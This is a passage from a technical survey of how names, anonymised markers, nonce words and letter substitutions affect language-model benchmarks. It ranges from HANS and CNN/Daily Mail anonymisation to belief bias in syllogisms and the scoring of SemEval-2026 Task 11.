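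McCoy and colleagues call this the *lexical overlap heuristic*. It depends on words being repeated, not on what the words are, so it is not a lexical shortcut in the sense used here. A symbolic version would not expose it, because "The X was paid by the Y" overlaps with "The X paid the Y" just as much as the original sentences do.

Training on MultiNLI encourages the heuristic. It gives the right answer for 2,158 training examples and the wrong one for 261, so p(entailment | full overlap) is about 0.89. Two narrower versions are more accurate. One assumes that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words (1,274 right, 72 wrong), and the other that it entails any complete grammatical unit within it (1,004 right, 58 wrong). In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model can keep the heuristic and handle these cases with a second crude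 rule about negation.

The researchers built a test called HANS in which the heuristics fail half the time. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" because it is implausible, without considering whether one sentence in the pair follows from the other.

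They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, one of the best models at the time. All four did well on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, they were almost always right when the answer was entailment. When the answer was not entailment, they mostly scored below 10 per cent, although guessing would give 50. BERT scored 0 per cent on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The cause was probably the training data more than the network, because the same version of BERT did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data also reduced the problem.

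These results describe the models of 2018 and 2019, and later models are less prone to such errors. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) examined overlap heuristics in inference, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension. It found that larger models were much less likely to use these heuristics, and that longer training led models to stop using them. Bandel and colleagues attribute the larger models' advantage to their pretraining.

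People also usually test current models on a benchmark without first training them on its examples, whereas BERT learned its habits from thousands of MultiNLI examples. A current model therefore can't learn that crowd workers often contradict a caption by writing "sleeping", unless the dataset was in its pretraining text. But it can still sometimes pick the right option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question. Pretraining also teaches a model which words generally tend to go together, and that can be enough to answer a question about a text without reading it.

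### News stories without names

*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) gives three examples based on headlines in the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, each with a word replaced by X: a bra helps to beat breast X, saccharin might help beat X, and fish oils might help fight prostate X. A program that has only counted word sequences in the *Daily Mail* will fill in "cancer" each time, without looking at the articles.

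Hermann and colleagues wanted questions that could be answered only from the article. They collected about 93,000 articles from the broadcaster CNN and 220,000 from the *Daily Mail*, all with bullet-point summaries. Replacing one name in a bullet point with X made a question, and the article was the text to read. This gave over a million questions. To remove the help from familiar names, they took three more steps:

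1. Software for *coreference*, which works out which expressions refer to the same thing, grouped the mentions of each entity in an article and its question.
2. A marker such as ent212 replaced every mention of an entity.
3. The program shuffled the markers at random each time it loaded an item.

In one example, the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson becomes ent212, the BBC becomes ent381, and the producer Clarkson allegedly struck becomes ent193. The question is which producer will not press charges against ent212. Someone who remembers the story could answer the original question without the article, but not the anonymised one.

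The third step matters because a model can learn the associations of a fixed marker just as it learns those of a name. If "cancer" were ent17 in every article, a model would learn that ent17 is something people hope to beat. Numbering the entities afresh for each article would prevent this, but a model sees the same items many times in training and could still memorise that the answer to a particular question is ent193. If the numbers followed the order of mention, a low number would also show that the article introduces the entity early. After a random shuffle, the number gives no information about which entity is the answer.

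Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016), in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*, studied how a network called the Stanford Reader uses markers like these. The network builds a list of numbers for each position in the article, and they measured how well this list matched the embedding of each marker. The average match was 10.7 at positions where the marker stood, 2.3 one word away, and −0.6 at positions without it. The markers were useful only as pointers to places in the text, and the network had learned to use them that way.

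Shuffling removes only the information carried by the names, which weakens the claim by Hermann and colleagues that scores on their questions "truly" measure reading comprehension. A reader can still tell whom an anonymised news story is mainly about. The answer is the article's most frequently mentioned entity in 30.5 per cent of the CNN questions, although an article contains about 26 entities on average, and it is among the five most frequent in 70.6 per cent.

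### Questions that nobody could answer any more

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, studied how much reading the questions required. They built a classifier from eight simple features of each entity, such as how often it occurs and whether the words next to it match the words next to the blank. It answered 67.9 per cent of the CNN test questions correctly, compared with 63.8 per cent for the best of Hermann and colleagues' neural networks. On the development set, the classifier scored 67.1 per cent. Removing the feature for matching neighbouring words alone lowered this to 60.5, and removing the frequency feature alone lowered it to 63.7. A better neural network reached 73.6 per cent on the CNN test.

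Chen and colleagues also renumbered the markers in order of first appearance, which made training faster and raised the network's score by 0.9 points on CNN and 0.6 on the *Daily Mail*. They don't explain the gain, but it may come from the new numbers showing the order in which entities are first mentioned. The position of an entity's first mention was one of the classifier's useful features.

They then went through 100 CNN questions by hand:

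| What the question required | Questions | Network's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the same words in the article | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Could not be answered because of a coreference error | 8 | 3 |
| Too ambiguous or hard for people to answer confidently | 17 | 1 |

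In a sample of 100 questions, a quarter had no answer that a careful reader could be sure of. The true proportion could easily be anywhere from a sixth to a third, but even a sixth is a lot. The coreference errors come directly from the rewriting. In one case, the software gave a single organisation two markers, so the question and the sentence that answered it seemed to be about different organisations. This is the reverse of the collisions described earlier, in which two things share a name.

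Anonymisation also stops readers from using knowledge they normally rely on. One question asked whose plane crashed because of snow and pilot error, and the article, with its names replaced by numbers, didn't make the answer clear. Chen and colleagues didn't check the 17 questions with the names restored, so some may have been unanswerable even with the names.

The network answered 70 of the 75 clear questions correctly. Chen and colleagues concluded that such systems were already near the ceiling, and that most of the task was finding the one relevant sentence. In terms of Messick's two threats, the rewriting had reduced the irrelevant help from famous names but added irrelevant errors. It also left out part of what readers do, which is to connect a text with what they already know.

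### Markers that make a test easier

Markers can reveal which names refer to the same entity. If ent212 replaces "Jeremy Clarkson" in one sentence and "Clarkson" in the next, the model no longer has to work out that these are the same man. Chen and colleagues pointed this out, and Wang and colleagues measured the effect.

Wang and colleagues used Who-did-What, a dataset of 127,000 questions about news stories that keeps the original names. The Stanford Reader, a neural network, answered 45.8 per cent of the test questions correctly. After they anonymised the dataset and retrained the network, it answered 64.5 per cent correctly. The natural-symbolic gap was −18.7 points, so the anonymised version was much easier.

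Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gain. With anonymised text, the network has to learn embeddings for only a handful of possible answers, instead of one for every name in the news. Removing the meaning of the names may help it keep track of who is who separately from what the text says about them. The markers also show where each candidate occurs. To test this last idea, they left the names in place and added a numerical label at every mention of a candidate. This version scored 64.4 per cent, practically the same as the anonymised one, so removing the meanings was not necessary for the gain. But with the labels, the network also chose between five numbers instead of thousands of names, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing where the candidates were and how much from having fewer possible answers.

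Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *CliCR*, made a more direct comparison with about 100,000 questions on medical case reports. They blanked out a medical term in a report's list of lessons, and the model had to find it in the report. In one question, the missing term is what doctors should avoid by reducing steroids gradually, and the answer is "relapse". They prepared three versions of the text, with medical terms left as ordinary words, marked as single units but with their wording kept, or replaced with anonymous markers. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, then the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words.

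| Network | Ordinary text | Terms marked | Terms marked and anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated-Attention Reader | 14.9 / 33.9 | 22.2 / 30.2 | 24.5 / 33.2 |
| Stanford Reader | not applicable | 6.1 / 11.4 | 19.6 / 27.2 |

Both networks improve from the second column to the third, which removes the wording but keeps the marking. Šuster and Daelemans explain the Stanford Reader's gain the same way Wang and colleagues do, saying that anonymisation reduces the possible answers from every medical term in the collection (over half a million) to a few hundred markers. The Gated-Attention Reader gains much less because it chooses among positions in the text and doesn't need a separate embedding for each answer.

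When the terms are marked (second column), the Gated-Attention Reader gets more answers exactly right than with ordinary text (first column), but its F1 score is lower. With ordinary text it tends to give answers that are too long, such as "interval CT scans of the chest" for "chest CT", which get partial credit but are not exact matches. Marking also turns "chest CT" into one new word with no pretrained embedding, although the network has good embeddings for "chest" and "CT". The marked terms therefore carry less meaning for the network than they would for a doctor, so the comparison probably underestimates what real words contribute.

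The questions could also rarely be answered from their wording alone, so anonymisation had few shortcuts to remove. A language model that saw only the question, and not the report, got 2.1 per cent exactly right. On a sample of the questions in their original wording, a reader with medical training had an F1 score of 53.7 and one without it 45.1, and most of the difference came from questions that required knowledge of the subject. If the test is meant to measure understanding of medical reports, anonymisation therefore removes part of what it should measure.

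### Training on placeholders

Placeholders can also prevent shortcuts during training. Replacing specific words with general labels is called *delexicalisation*. Suntwal and colleagues tried several kinds in fact verification, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. They trained a network on FEVER, a collection based on Wikipedia, and tested it on both FEVER and the Fake News Challenge, a collection of news claims.

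| Treatment of names | Tested on FEVER | Tested on the Fake News Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 83.4% | 48.9% |
| Names deleted | 75.3% | 40.2% |
| Type only ("organization") | 76.2% | 46.3% |
| Type and number ("organization-c1") | 82.3% | 53.6% |

With the original words, the network did well on FEVER but poorly on the other collection, as one would expect if it had learned to associate phrases like "American Author" with particular labels. When numbered tokens replaced the names, its score fell by only about a point on FEVER and rose by nearly five on the other collection.

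Numbering the labels makes a big difference, because when every organisation becomes "organization", the network can't tell whether the claim and the evidence concern the same one. This is the collision problem again, and scores with the unnumbered labels are lower than with the original words on both collections. Numbered labels avoid the problem as long as the software recognises the names. In one example, it labelled "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the link between them was lost.

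Suntwal and colleagues also tried replacing ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad categories such as "motion". For a network trained on the Fake News Challenge and tested on FEVER, this method scored highest, at 51.8 per cent, over ten points more than with the original words. But on the Fake News Challenge itself, it scored 45.5 per cent, compared with 69.4 per cent when only names were replaced, each by its type. The best number of words to replace therefore depended on which data the network was trained and tested on.

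### Words that only seem new

Some tests use particular words because they are meant to be new to the person being tested, not because of their meaning. In the 1950s, the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a picture of a "wug" and then two of them, to see if they would say "wugs". A child who does has applied a rule, because they have never heard anyone say "wugs". Answering "slugs" for a picture of two slugs would show little, since the child may have heard that word before.

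*Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) uses this comparison to criticise COGS, a benchmark in which a model learns to translate sentences into logical formulas. The model sees some words in only one grammatical role, such as "hedgehog" as a subject ("The hedgehog saw the cat"), and must then handle them in another ("The cat saw the hedgehog"). This is a fair test for a network with no prior training. But Google's T5 model, which had scored about 83 per cent, had already learned from a trillion tokens of web text, where "hedgehog" surely appears as an object too.

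Kim and colleagues replaced these words in two ways. They used strings like "bahufowu" and "dvalcxw", after checking that none occurred in T5's pretraining text, and they separately tried adding new tokens to T5's vocabulary. They trained T5 on each version until it had learned the training examples perfectly. Its score fell to between 64 and 69 per cent with the strings, and to 32 per cent at best with the new tokens. They conclude that earlier results had overestimated the model's ability to generalise.

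They also made a control test with new sentences in which the replaced words keep the role they had in training. The next table compares it with the part of the main test where the same words have a new role.

| Replacement for words like "hedgehog" | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| Strings, four kinds | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New tokens with random embeddings | 79% | 37% |
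| New tokens with an average of existing embeddings | 38% | 7% |
| Tokens left unused in T5's pretraining | 40% | 7% |

With the strings, T5 did no worse in the new role than in the familiar one, so its lower score doesn't show that it had trouble moving a word to a new role, which is what COGS is meant to measure. T5 may have had trouble processing the strings, or knowing "hedgehog" from pretraining may have helped it in both roles. But with the new tokens, T5 did much worse when the role changed, so the loss is much larger than difficulty with an unfamiliar symbol would explain.

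Kim and colleagues also ruled out that T5 never produced the new tokens, because about 97 per cent of its answers in the new-role test contained at least one. The very low scores for the last two kinds may be related to similar embeddings. Lazić and colleagues found that the embeddings of unused tokens drift together, and tokens that start from the same average are already close together.

Pretraining caused much of the difficulty. A small version of T5 with no pretraining scored 75 per cent with the new tokens, while the fully pretrained version of the same size scored only 28 per cent. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment with replaced words and likewise found that scores dropped drastically for pretrained models but not for models without pretraining. "Hedgehog" and "bahufowu" are equally meaningless to a network before training, so swapping them only renames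 a token, whereas for a pretrained model the swap replaces a familiar word with an unfamiliar one.

A related problem affects models that match pictures with captions. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues asked whether higher scores on tests of combining concepts come from success on new combinations or on ones that had appeared in training. On artificial data, where they could control exactly which combinations appeared in training, accuracy fell steadily as fewer of the tested combinations were familiar.

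### Pretraining on text without names

Another way to keep a model from using its knowledge of names in a test is to remove the names from its pretraining text. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, using small models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters trained on up to 20 billion tokens. Software replaced the names of people, places, organisations, products and other entities with a type and an arbitrary identifier, which stayed the same within a document but not between documents. Numbers, dates and pronouns were left unchanged. For each model, they also trained a matching standard model on the original text.

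The software missed about 13 per cent of names, and a description such as "the 44th President" can still reveal who is meant. Hermann and colleagues used coreference software, but Cohen and colleagues didn't, so their method usually gave "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different markers.

Even so, the knowledgeless models learned few facts about named things. After the largest training run, the standard model correctly answered 33.8 per cent of one set of factual questions without any supporting text, and the knowledgeless model 3.7 per cent. A question about where "Person74" was born is unanswerable, but in a separate experiment the score was just as low when the researchers left the real names in the questions. When a passage containing the answer came with the question, the knowledgeless model did better than the standard one, scoring 56.7 per cent against 49.8 on SQuAD, a set of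 questions about Wikipedia passages.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model with less knowledge of its own relies more on the evidence it is given, and some of their results support this. In one experiment, the two kinds of model scored almost the same with a complete text (92.0 and 91.2 per cent). After the researchers inserted irrelevant or misleading sentences, the knowledgeless model fell to 82.6 per cent and the standard one to 78.5.

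But the knowledgeless models also had easier texts. In the main experiments, they got questions and passages with the names already marked, while their counterparts got ordinary text. Wang and colleagues had shown ten years earlier how much marking can help. The markers here show where each name begins and ends and what type of thing it stands for, though they don't connect different names for the same person.

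Another experiment suggests that forgetting facts is not the whole explanation. The researchers continued training a standard model on anonymised text. Its average score on factual questions with supporting text rose from 43.1 to 46.8 per cent, about three quarters of the way to the 48.1 of a model trained on anonymised text from the start. Yet it retained most of its factual knowledge, scoring 28.5 per cent without supporting text, compared with 34.1 before and 2.9 for the fully anonymised model. A model with only half of the names replaced throughout pretraining scored lower without supporting text, at 20.9 per cent, but reached only 44.5 with it.

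Training and testing the standard models on marked text for each task would show how much of the advantage comes from the marking. Cohen and colleagues did the reverse and gave a knowledgeless model ordinary text. Its score on FEVER fell from 93.8 to 89.6, while its results on everyday reasoning barely changed. These figures are hard to interpret because some don't fit the main results. On CommonsenseQA, the knowledgeless model scores about 70 per cent in this experiment but at most 48.3 in the main experiments.

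## How beliefs about the content affect judgements of logic

Familiar words can help or mislead in a test of logic, because the solver already has an opinion about the conclusion. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises don't have to be true, so "All fish can sing. Trout are fish. So trout can sing" is valid. A *content effect* is a change in judgements of validity caused by how believable or familiar the content is.

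### Cards, beer and cigarettes

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a famous reasoning problem in the 1960s. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or just A, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. Johnson-Laird and Wason (1970) pooled early experiments and found that only five of 128 participants had chosen the right pair.

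Griggs and Cox (1982) asked students to imagine they were police officers checking the rule that if a person is drinking beer, that person must be over 19. The cards showed a beer, a Coke, the age 22 and the age 16. Of the 40 students, 29 chose the right cards, the beer and the 16, while none of them solved a version with letters and numbers.

Familiar words only partly explain why people do better with the drinking-age rule than with the card rule. Manktelow and Evans (1979) found no improvement with rules like "If I eat haddock, then I drink gin". The card rule is a claim that may be false, whereas the drinking-age rule is a requirement that people may break. Cheng and Holyoak (1985) kept the content abstract but used a requirement: "If one is to take action A, then one must first satisfy precondition P." Sixty-one per cent of participants solved this version, compared with 19 per cent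 for a card version. So a tester who replaces the drinking-age rule with the card rule changes the kind of question as well as the words.

*Syllogisms* allow a cleaner comparison. They have two premises and a conclusion, which relate three terms through "all", "no", "some" or "some … not". Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) used the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everybody knows this to be true. (As far as the premises go, expensive cigarettes could be the only addictive things.) Over three experiments, participants accepted these shares of the arguments as valid:

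| Conclusion | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% |

Participants accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones in both rows, so they responded to logic. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Psychologists call this *belief bias*.

### What invented words and letters take away

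The following arguments all have the same invalid form.

| Content | Argument | What belief suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | All birds are animals. All sparrows are animals. So all sparrows are birds. | Accept it (wrong) |
| Unbelievable | All birds are animals. All trout are animals. So all trout are birds. | Reject it (right) |
| Nonce | All wumpuses are zorfs. All plims are zorfs. So all plims are wumpuses. | Nothing |
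| Letters | All A are B. All C are B. So all C are A. | Nothing |

If the form is valid, belief would help in the first row and mislead in the second. Nonce words and letters remove the belief, and so remove both effects. Whether the score rises or falls depends on which effect was more common in the original test.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, answering without written reasoning, averaged 99 per cent on syllogisms where belief suggests the right answer and 64 per cent where it suggests the wrong one. Suppose it scored 80 per cent on nonce versions (an invented figure). The natural-symbolic gap would be +19 points on a test of only the first kind, −16 on a test of only the second, and under 2 on a test with equal numbers of both. Someone who saw only the last figure might conclude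 that content made no difference.

Nonce words can also remove an unstated premise. The argument "No flower is a tree. All flowers are plants. So some plants are not trees" is valid only if we assume that flowers exist. Readers know that they do, but if "flower" is replaced with "wumpus", they don't know whether any wumpuses exist. Traditional logic assumes that every term applies to something, but modern logic doesn't, so a tester who uses nonce words should state which convention applies.

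Letters and nonce words may not be equivalent either. "All A are B" looks like an exercise from a logic textbook, and a model may treat it as one. "All wumpuses are zorfs" looks more like an ordinary statement about unfamiliar animals.

### Studies of older language models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) tested models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks: natural language inference, syllogisms and Wason's task. It compared content that agrees with common beliefs, content that violates them and nonsense. Like people, the models did better when the content supported the logical answer. A later version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), added more models and new human participants. It confirmed the general pattern, but on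 Wason's task people did much worse than the large models and made different kinds of errors.

Saparov and He (2023) built a test called PrOntoQA for *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. A program generates a small *ontology*, a set of statements about which categories belong to which others, and a question about whether a claim about an individual follows from it. In a true ontology, cats are carnivores and carnivores are mammals. A false one relates real categories incorrectly, and a fictional one uses made-up words such as "wumpus". The proofs have one, three or five steps. The researchers checked the model's written reasoning by translating each step into logic.

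The strongest model Saparov and He tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, did about as well with fictional ontologies as with false ones, and clearly better with true ones. Its score with true ontologies didn't drop when the number of steps rose from three to five, and they suggest that it used its knowledge to skip steps. In this test, agreeing with the model's knowledge helped its score more than contradicting that knowledge hurt it. The model could usually carry out a single step correctly but had trouble choosing the right step when several were available.

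These older results come from models far weaker than current ones, which often judge simple syllogisms almost perfectly.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tested five models from 2024 on problems with believable, unbelievable and nonce content. One set of problems was about obligation and permission, such as whether "You may do it" follows from "You must do it". The other set consisted of syllogisms with a rule as a premise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly.

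| Model | Obligation and permission: believable / unbelievable / nonce | Syllogisms: believable / unbelievable / nonce |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0 / 72.3 / 87.3 | 83.1 / 78.8 / 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 / 79.1 / 81.4 | 75.0 / 66.3 / 67.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5 / 76.4 / 75.0 | 71.3 / 71.3 / 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0 / 72.7 / 60.0 | 60.6 / 66.9 / 41.3 |
| Phi-4 | 88.0 / 75.9 / 84.1 | 79.4 / 68.8 / 78.8 |

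All five models did best on believable problems about obligation, although Ozeki and colleagues describe Phi-4 as an exception that does best on unbelievable content. Their published table has Phi-4's figures for believable and unbelievable problems the wrong way round. The other models' percentages fit 200 believable and 220 unbelievable problems, but the table gives Phi-4 88.0 per cent on unbelievable problems, and 88.0 per cent of 220 is not a whole number. With the two figures exchanged, the counts add up exactly to Phi-4's overall score of 82.5 per cent.

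Three of the models in the first set scored between their other two results on nonce content, as one would expect if it only removed the influence of belief. The two Llama models scored lowest on it. On syllogisms, the smaller one scored below the 50 per cent it would get by guessing, so the nonce words must have had some other effect. They may have been hard to process or made one of the two answers more likely. At least one nonce item also contained a meaningful word. It included the statement that it is not obligatory "to flibbertigibbet", and a flibbertigibbet is a talkative person.

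### How SemEval-2026 measured the effect

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions for language-processing systems, devoted Task 11 of 2026 to syllogisms. Systems had to judge whether each argument was valid, regardless of whether its content was believable (labelled "plausible" or "implausible"). In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The main English test had 191 arguments. Other parts of the competition added irrelevant premises, used 12 languages, or did both.

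Suppose that a system has these accuracies:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98 | 95 |
| Invalid | 70 | 90 |

The *intra-plausibility effect* compares valid with invalid arguments within each column:

(|98 − 70| + |95 − 90|) / 2 = 16.5

The *cross-plausibility effect* compares plausible with implausible arguments within each row:

(|98 − 95| + |70 − 90|) / 2 = 11.5

The *total content effect* is the average of the two, 14.

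Only the cross-plausibility effect directly measures the influence of belief. A system that answered "invalid" to everything would score 0 on it but 100 on the other measure, so its total content effect would be 50 even though it ignored the content. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) reports a less extreme real case, in which a language model extracted the logical form of each argument and a program called a solver checked it. This method correctly judged 98 per cent of the invalid arguments but only 52 per cent of the valid ones, because extraction errors usually broke the link between premises and conclusion. Its total content effect was 26.28, but its cross-plausibility effect, calculated from its average accuracies in the four groups, was only about 2.

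Absolute differences also hide the direction of an effect. If the two columns of the example were swapped, the total would still be 14, even though the system would do better when belief favours the wrong answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues keep the sign by averaging the advantage of plausible over implausible content for valid arguments with the reverse advantage for invalid ones. Their measure gives +11.5 points for the example and −11.5 with the columns swapped. The answers that Evans and colleagues collected would give +47, compared with +35 for Qwen2.5-32B without written reasoning, though the arguments were different.

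SemEval's website describes the ranking as the ratio of accuracy to total content effect. That would mean dividing by zero for a system with no effect. The papers by competitors, including Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give a different formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + total content effect))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With equal numbers in each group, the example system has an accuracy of 88.25 per cent and a score of 88.25 / (1 + ln 15), or 23.8. The plain ratio would be 6.3. The published results fit the logarithmic formula.

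This score punishes the first few errors severely. A system that gets one argument wrong out of 191 has an accuracy of 99.5 per cent and a total content effect of about 1, so its score is 58 instead of 100. Kartáč and colleagues worked out how large an effect to expect by chance. Suppose that a system judges every argument correctly with probability *a*, whatever its content, and that each group has N arguments. Its measured accuracy in a group then has a standard deviation of 100√(a(1 − a)/N) points. The difference between two groups has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and the average size of a normally distributed difference is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected content effect is therefore about

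200√(a(1 − a)/(πN))

An unbiased system with 98 per cent accuracy and 48 arguments per group would be expected to show a content effect of 2.3 by chance, which lowers its score to about 45. Only four entries in the main English test showed a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased system would. Most of the score differences near the top of the ranking are therefore weak evidence of how much belief affects the systems' judgements.

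### Systems that abstract the terms or call a solver

Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with A, B and C in place of its terms. A program then looked up the argument's form in a list of valid ones. Of the 256 possible syllogism forms, 24 are valid. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also used a lookup and reported a perfect score. Kartáč and colleagues instead had a small model, Qwen3 4B, translate each sentence into first-order logic, then used a theorem prover to check whether the argument was valid.

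Two other groups each trained a model to judge the arguments directly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on arguments in which placeholders replaced real entities. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a much smaller network on over 23,000 examples. They generated most of these by filling the 256 forms with real nouns, gibberish or symbols.

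| System | What judges validity | Accuracy | Total content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues, model only | Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| Muhamad and colleagues, terms replaced | Lookup | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Theorem prover | 95.3% | 3.2 | 39.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned model | 96.3% | 2.2 | 44.9 |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Small trained network | 100% | 0 | 100 |

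The first two rows differ by only a few answers, despite their very different scores. Beliefs about cats or fish cannot affect a lookup table, so they can affect such a system only while the model is extracting the form. The score measures how well the model recognises which expressions name the same category and what "not all" or "without exception" means. It does not measure the ability to set a belief aside when judging an argument.

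Extraction can introduce errors that change the argument. Muhamad and colleagues illustrate their extraction method with an argument whose premises are that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and that any animal that enjoys this is a feline. The printed rewrite changes "some" to "all" and leaves out the mice.

Belief may also influence the extraction. Akinfaderin and Diallo used the solver only when five language-model judges split three to two. The solver overruled the majority 30 times and was correct in 19 of those cases. In the other 11 it rejected a valid argument, and eight of those arguments had unbelievable content. One premise was that there are no humans that are not made of glass, meaning that all humans are made of glass. The extraction turned this into the claim that no humans are made of glass. The double negative alone may have caused this error, and eight out of 11 is weak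 evidence of a bias.

Putting an argument into logical notation doesn't by itself remove its content, because a formula can still contain a predicate called "computer". When Kartáč and colleagues had Qwen3 4B judge the formulas itself, it was right 79 per cent of the time, with a content effect of 20. It did better on the original English, with 84 per cent and an effect of 15. The translation helped only when the theorem prover judged the formulas instead, which gave 96 per cent and an effect of 2. These figures come from 500 training examples, not the official test.

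Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also found no consistent benefit from notation. They trained small models on the arguments in English, in first-order logic or in other notations. The content effect was 9.57 with English and 31.25 with first-order logic alone, though the latter figure fell to 3.50 if the model had first trained on another collection of logic problems. But accuracy with first-order logic was only 61 and 66 per cent, compared with 90 and 93 for English. A low content effect means little at such accuracies, because a system that guessed at random would also have one.

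Shaikh and colleagues credit their symbolic training examples with much of the system's success. In the English test, however, every variant they tried scored perfectly. In the multilingual test, the percentages correspond to one or two errors in 192 with symbolic examples and one to three without. In one comparison, adding the symbolic examples raised the errors from one to two. The network had also trained on all 256 forms, so its perfect English score shows that it recognises known forms in new wording, but not that it could work out an unfamiliar kind of argument.

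### How validity and plausibility mix inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of content effects in ten models' *activations*, the numbers that each layer of a network computes as it processes text. They used 1,280 syllogisms built from ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They recorded the activations just before the model answered, then averaged them separately for the arguments it labelled valid and those it labelled invalid. Subtracting the second average from the first gave a *validity vector*. They made a *plausibility vector* in the same way from single statements that the model labelled true or false.

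In the two models they report in most detail, the vectors had a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. As a check, they compared the validity vector with vectors for harmlessness and for being the broader of two categories, and found similarities between −0.17 and 0.13. Across models and prompts, when the similarity between the original vectors was 0.1 higher, the content effect was on average about 5.6 points larger.

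Adding the plausibility vector to the model's activations in a late layer often made it answer "valid" when it would otherwise have called an argument invalid, and subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. The validity vector also changed judgements about whether statements were true. This shows that the similarity between the two vectors can affect answers.

It is less clear what the vectors represent. They may partly reflect a general tendency to say yes, since "valid" and "true" both express agreement, while "harmless" and "broader category" don't. Their location in late layers, just before the answer, makes this more likely. A control task in which agreeing has nothing to do with truth would help to test this.

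Written reasoning reduced the content effect without making the vectors for validity and plausibility measurably less similar. For Qwen2.5-32B, the effect fell from 35 points to under 10, and accuracy rose from 82 to 95 per cent. So a model can represent validity and plausibility similarly and still mostly prevent plausibility from affecting its judgements of validity if it works through the steps.

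Akinfaderin and Diallo report that Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) found a mechanism that handles syllogisms by suppressing the term the premises share and passing on the information needed for the conclusion. Other attention units, which carry beliefs about the world, can interfere with this mechanism.

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to use letters to reduce the influence of belief on judgements of logic. They paired 2,780 English syllogisms with versions in which letters replace the terms. They trained small added networks to predict, from a model's activations for a worded argument, its activations for the lettered version. They then blended these predictions into the model's middle layers while it judged new arguments. Their score multiplies accuracy by 1 minus the gap in accuracy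 between arguments where belief agrees with logic and those where it doesn't. Averaged over six models, the score rose from 58.1 to 97.0 in English, compared with 72.0 for step-by-step prompting and 95.9 for fine-tuning. The same networks, trained only on English, raised it from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

Maraia and colleagues conclude that the method makes the models reason about structure. But the training used the right answers, pulling each prediction towards a lettered argument with the same validity and away from one with the opposite validity. The added networks may therefore have learned to tell valid from invalid arguments themselves and passed the result to the model. The data contained only 24 logical forms, and nothing in the description suggests that the researchers kept any of them out of training. Testing on forms absent from training would show whether the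 method works on new structures.

### Is sensitivity to content a mistake?

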